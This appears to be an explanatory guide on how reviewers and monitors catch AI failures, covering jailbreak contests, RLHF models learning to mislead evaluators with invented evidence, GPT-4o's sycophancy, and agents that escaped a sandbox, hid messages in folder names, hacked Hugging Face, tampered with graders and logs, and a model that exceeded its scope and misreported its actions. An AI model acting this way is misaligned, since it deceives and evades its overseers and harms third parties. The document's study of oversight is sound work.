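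An organiser can make a sample more informative by choosing answers that are more likely to be dangerous. Suppose a filter selects 1% of all answers, including 80% of the dangerous ones. Then 0.8% of the selected answers are dangerous, so a sample of 2,000 of them would contain about 16, instead of the 0.2 expected in a random sample of all answers. But a clean review of the selected answers would reveal nothing about the 20% of dangerous answers that the filter misses, so the organiser still needs a random sample of the rest.

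### People paid to look for failures

An organiser can pay people to provoke dangerous answers instead of waiting for them to appear. In a public red-teaming contest, participants win prizes for making an AI system break its rules. A bug bounty pays a fixed reward for each confirmed failure of a specified kind.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 AI agents with hidden or misleading instructions. More than 60,000 succeeded, making agents do things like access data without permission. Reviewers reading a random sample of ordinary work might have seen none of these failures, because ordinary users rarely try to cause them.

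The success rate of about 3% depends on how skilled the participants were and how often they repeated an attack that worked, so it doesn't estimate how often the agents would fail in everyday use. A random sample can estimate the everyday rate, but it is likely to miss rare failures that a contest can show are possible.

An organiser should not treat a long search that finds no safety failure as proof that none exists. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested filters meant to block requests for help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that bug-bounty participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question, and found none. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public. Of 339 participants, four got past all eight levels of the test, one of them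 with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the results are not a strict before-and-after comparison.

A participant earns the full reward even for a failure that nobody else has noticed, as with bonuses for flags that an expert confirms. But the organiser has to define in advance what counts as a failure. Participants who are paid for getting a chatbot to give weapons instructions have no financial reason to report that it has begun to praise bad business plans.

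### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Reviewers can also see a flawed answer and accept it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, makes this more likely. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people approve of, so the model can earn more reward by becoming more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

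The researchers used two small models typical of 2023. One answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve algorithm problems. Both tasks had reliable reference answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as human approval.

The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One learned from a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other from a reward model that imitated people who had judged answers and arguments without a time limit. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

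Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the question-answering task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

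Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy, and evaluators accepted far more wrong answers. The last two columns below, calculated from those results, show what share of wrong answers a majority vote of five evaluators would catch if their mistakes were independent and all wrong answers were equally hard to spot.

| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Caught by a majority of five before | After |
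|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 56% | 16% |
| Imitation of untimed judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 67% | 23% |
| Two easiest programming tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 84% | 54% |

In both question-answering versions, training lowered each evaluator's catch rate from above one half to below it. Under Condorcet's theorem, this means that a larger panel would catch more wrong answers before training but fewer after it. Before training, a majority of five would catch slightly more wrong answers than one evaluator. After training in the Arena version, it would catch about half as many as one evaluator.

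The evaluators also tended to make the same mistakes. In the programming task, two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If the truth were all they had in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their errors, so five evaluators provided less information than two independent ones would have.

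Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the result. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the version. When the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead of approval, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

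The trained models' mistakes had also become harder to find. The question-answering model still invented evidence, but the evidence was now relevant and plausible. In one argument it made up statistics on the economic benefits of free academic journals, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote longer, more convoluted code with fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the reference tests. An earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the reference tests but failed the first test that an evaluator tried.

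These results are out of date as measurements of any particular model, and they cover only two tasks under short time limits. An evaluator with an hour might have checked the invented statistics. The mechanism still matters for crowd review because developers can use the same reviewers to train and test a model. The model then learns in training which mistakes those reviewers overlook, and the reviewers overlook the same mistakes in testing.

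Evidence from 2026 suggests that models also learn to exploit the grader that controls their reward. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI examined how they had behaved in training and testing. Some had tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, for example by tampering with their outputs or injecting code into the grader's environment. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. However, this is OpenAI's interpretation of its own models' behavior, and it doesn't show that people would have noticed an attempt to deceive them.

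### AI critics that point reviewers to flaws

If reviewers miss flaws because they lack time, a second AI model can read the answer first and point out passages that look wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of this idea with CriticGPT, a model it trained to critique code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier reviewers had rated flawless.

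CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms rather than by finding more bugs.

How much a critic helps depends on what the reviewer does with its warnings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A reviewer working alone flags 30% of the wrong answers, a critic flags 80%, and each also flags 10% of the correct ones. When the critic gives no warning, the reviewer judges the answer as they would alone.

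| How the reviewer uses the critic | Wrong answers caught, out of 100 | Sound answers flagged, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 30 | 90 |
| Checks each warning and judges 75% of them correctly | 66 | 104 |
| Accepts every warning | 86 | 171 |

A reviewer who checks the warnings catches failures at more than twice the rate of a reviewer working alone, with slightly more false flags. Accepting every warning raises the catch rate further, but the reviewer then flags almost twice as many sound answers as they would alone. This may be acceptable if an expert examines every flag, but not if the flags go straight into training data, where they would teach a model that sound answers are wrong.

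A critic's warning is most useful when the reviewer can check it quickly. She can search the source in seconds for a quotation flagged as missing, but to check a warning that an argument is misleading, she has to judge the argument herself. She may defer to the critic instead, much as the workers in the Covid vaccination study adopted GPT-4's labels.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people fact-checking AI answers, supports this distinction. An AI assistant made the checkers more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than either alone.

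False alarms remain common in harder reviews. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers later cleared 13% of the tasks that the automated filter had flagged, and the AI investigators cleared 30%. These are good rates for a first filter.

If reviewers take an AI critic's silence as reassurance, the errors it misses are a bigger risk than its false alarms. A critic that resembles the model it checks may have learned from similar data and rewards, so it may miss that model's convincing mistakes. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect wrong programs. A similar probe had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work, but theirs did hardly better than chance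 on programs from their own trained model. An organiser should therefore test a critic on mistakes that have already fooled reviewers, not only on planted bugs.

### Flattery that only a comparison reveals

Some failures are changes in how often a model does something, which a reviewer cannot detect from one conversation. For example, a reviewer who sees ChatGPT praise a mediocre poem can reasonably call the reply kind, even if ChatGPT has become sycophantic and praises nearly every poem, plan and grievance.

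In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Ratings from ordinary users were probably part of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. How much the user ratings contributed is uncertain.

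The company then tested the update in three ways that bear on the decision to release it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations on fixed sets of questions | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |

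The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but did not test for it when deciding whether to launch a model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few experts' unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), reading the same account, thought the biggest mistake was that OpenAI had trusted its automated tests and A/B tests over its human testers. However, the testers' warning was vague, and a company that cancelled every release over a vague objection would release very little. It would have been more practical to delay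 the launch and find out what felt wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it had recognised a problem that the A/B test had not revealed. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

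User approval can rise while a model becomes more harmful. Suppose an update makes one reply in ten more flattering, and the chance of a thumbs-up for those replies rises from 60% to 75% while the rest stay at 60%. Overall approval rises to 61.5%, so the update looks like an improvement. If one flattering reply in 100 encourages someone to do something disastrous, that person may well have liked the reply when rating it, in which case the harm doesn't lower the score.

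In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not have solved this, and neither would giving more weight to users who often agree with the majority, since the majority seemed to like the GPT-4o update.

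Reviewers could have detected the change if OpenAI had asked them to look for it. Suppose the old version flatters users inappropriately in 10% of replies and the new one in 15%. Reviewers would need to grade about 690 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is a small job for a company of OpenAI's size, even with several reviewers per reply. The reviewers would have to judge flattery separately from overall quality. They would also have to recognise it, and many people miss subtle flattery.

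OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase, having already promised in its first statement to let more people give direct feedback before a launch. This feedback would help if testers used the model for weeks and answered specific questions about it. If they only pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI would repeat the test that had misled it.

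### Harmful acts in an agent's long record

An AI agent that uses a computer leaves a log of its actions. A reviewer who checks only the final result may see a correct answer and miss that the agent stole it. A reviewer who reads the log has to recognise the harmful steps among many ordinary ones.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents, which ran on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. But they could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and they exploited flaws in it to get online. They then looked for solutions to the test on Hugging Face.

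Agents also used Artifactory to exchange messages. In May, they began leaving notes in files there. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the service, they put messages in folder names instead. A reviewer who saw only one of these later steps would have seen an agent creating a folder. To understand it, she would have needed to read the folder's name and know that other agents were reading it too. Dividing the log between reviewers could therefore easily hide the pattern.

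People and monitoring tools noticed parts of this activity several times before OpenAI understood its importance:

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using Artifactory to communicate |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity tool detected agents scanning the network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop |
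| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed an Artifactory outage | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted security system flagged the break-in | Hugging Face removed the intruders and disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's cybersecurity tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and connected its agents to the attack on 20 July |

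The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff who investigated it found the message board and the agents' use of Artifactory to reach other parts of the network, but misjudged how serious the failure was. After the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

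OpenAI finally identified its own agents with help from the victim, Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

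Hugging Face, the target of the break-in, had detected it through its own security systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the alerts from those systems, and a combination of alerts exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. At ten seconds per event, one person would have needed about 47 hours just to read the log. Hugging Face says the agents did in hours what would usually take days.

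Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. An organiser who wants an AI critic to read dangerous material has to check that the critic will accept it, or the most serious cases may go unexamined.

Outside experts also studied the agents' behaviour, but only after the event. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and the other two for METR, both of which study risks from AI. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the findings under the same title, says that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that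 worked throughout ExploitGym, and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

Some of those efforts included attempts to tamper with logs. Successful tampering would be a serious problem for any reviewer, since it could remove the evidence. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigators considered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine. The account of the earlier warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

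OpenAI now relies more heavily on AI monitors that read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary tests, another system, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log OpenAI tried.

Both claims are plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what the failure looked like, and it acknowledges that hindsight made such behaviour easier for it to find. It gives no false-alarm rate for either claim. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless runs would produce 1,000 false alarms per million such runs. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless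 they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes a warning like the one on 27 June harder to dismiss, but frequent false alarms would pressure staff to dismiss warnings quickly.

Careful monitoring would also have helped earlier, during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. The copy matched perfectly, so the automated grader rewarded the agent, which made similar behaviour more likely. A reviewer who only compared the finished software with the original would have made the same mistake. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

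Pre-release tests did lead OpenAI to shelve a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always describe its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

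Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI's researchers spotted the behaviour during internal testing. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the judgment came from people and how much from automated grading.

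Before its release, the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had gone through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks like those OpenAI's staff give to its coding agent. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. By the same calculation, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 representative tasks could still occur in about one task in 18,000, even if the monitor recognised it every time.

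Reviewers have particular difficulty catching an agent that misreports its own work, because its summary may be clear and polite but still wrong. Reading the summary is quick, but to find the error, a reviewer has to compare it with the log of what the agent did. If the organiser pays for only five minutes per item, the reviewer has time only to read the summary.
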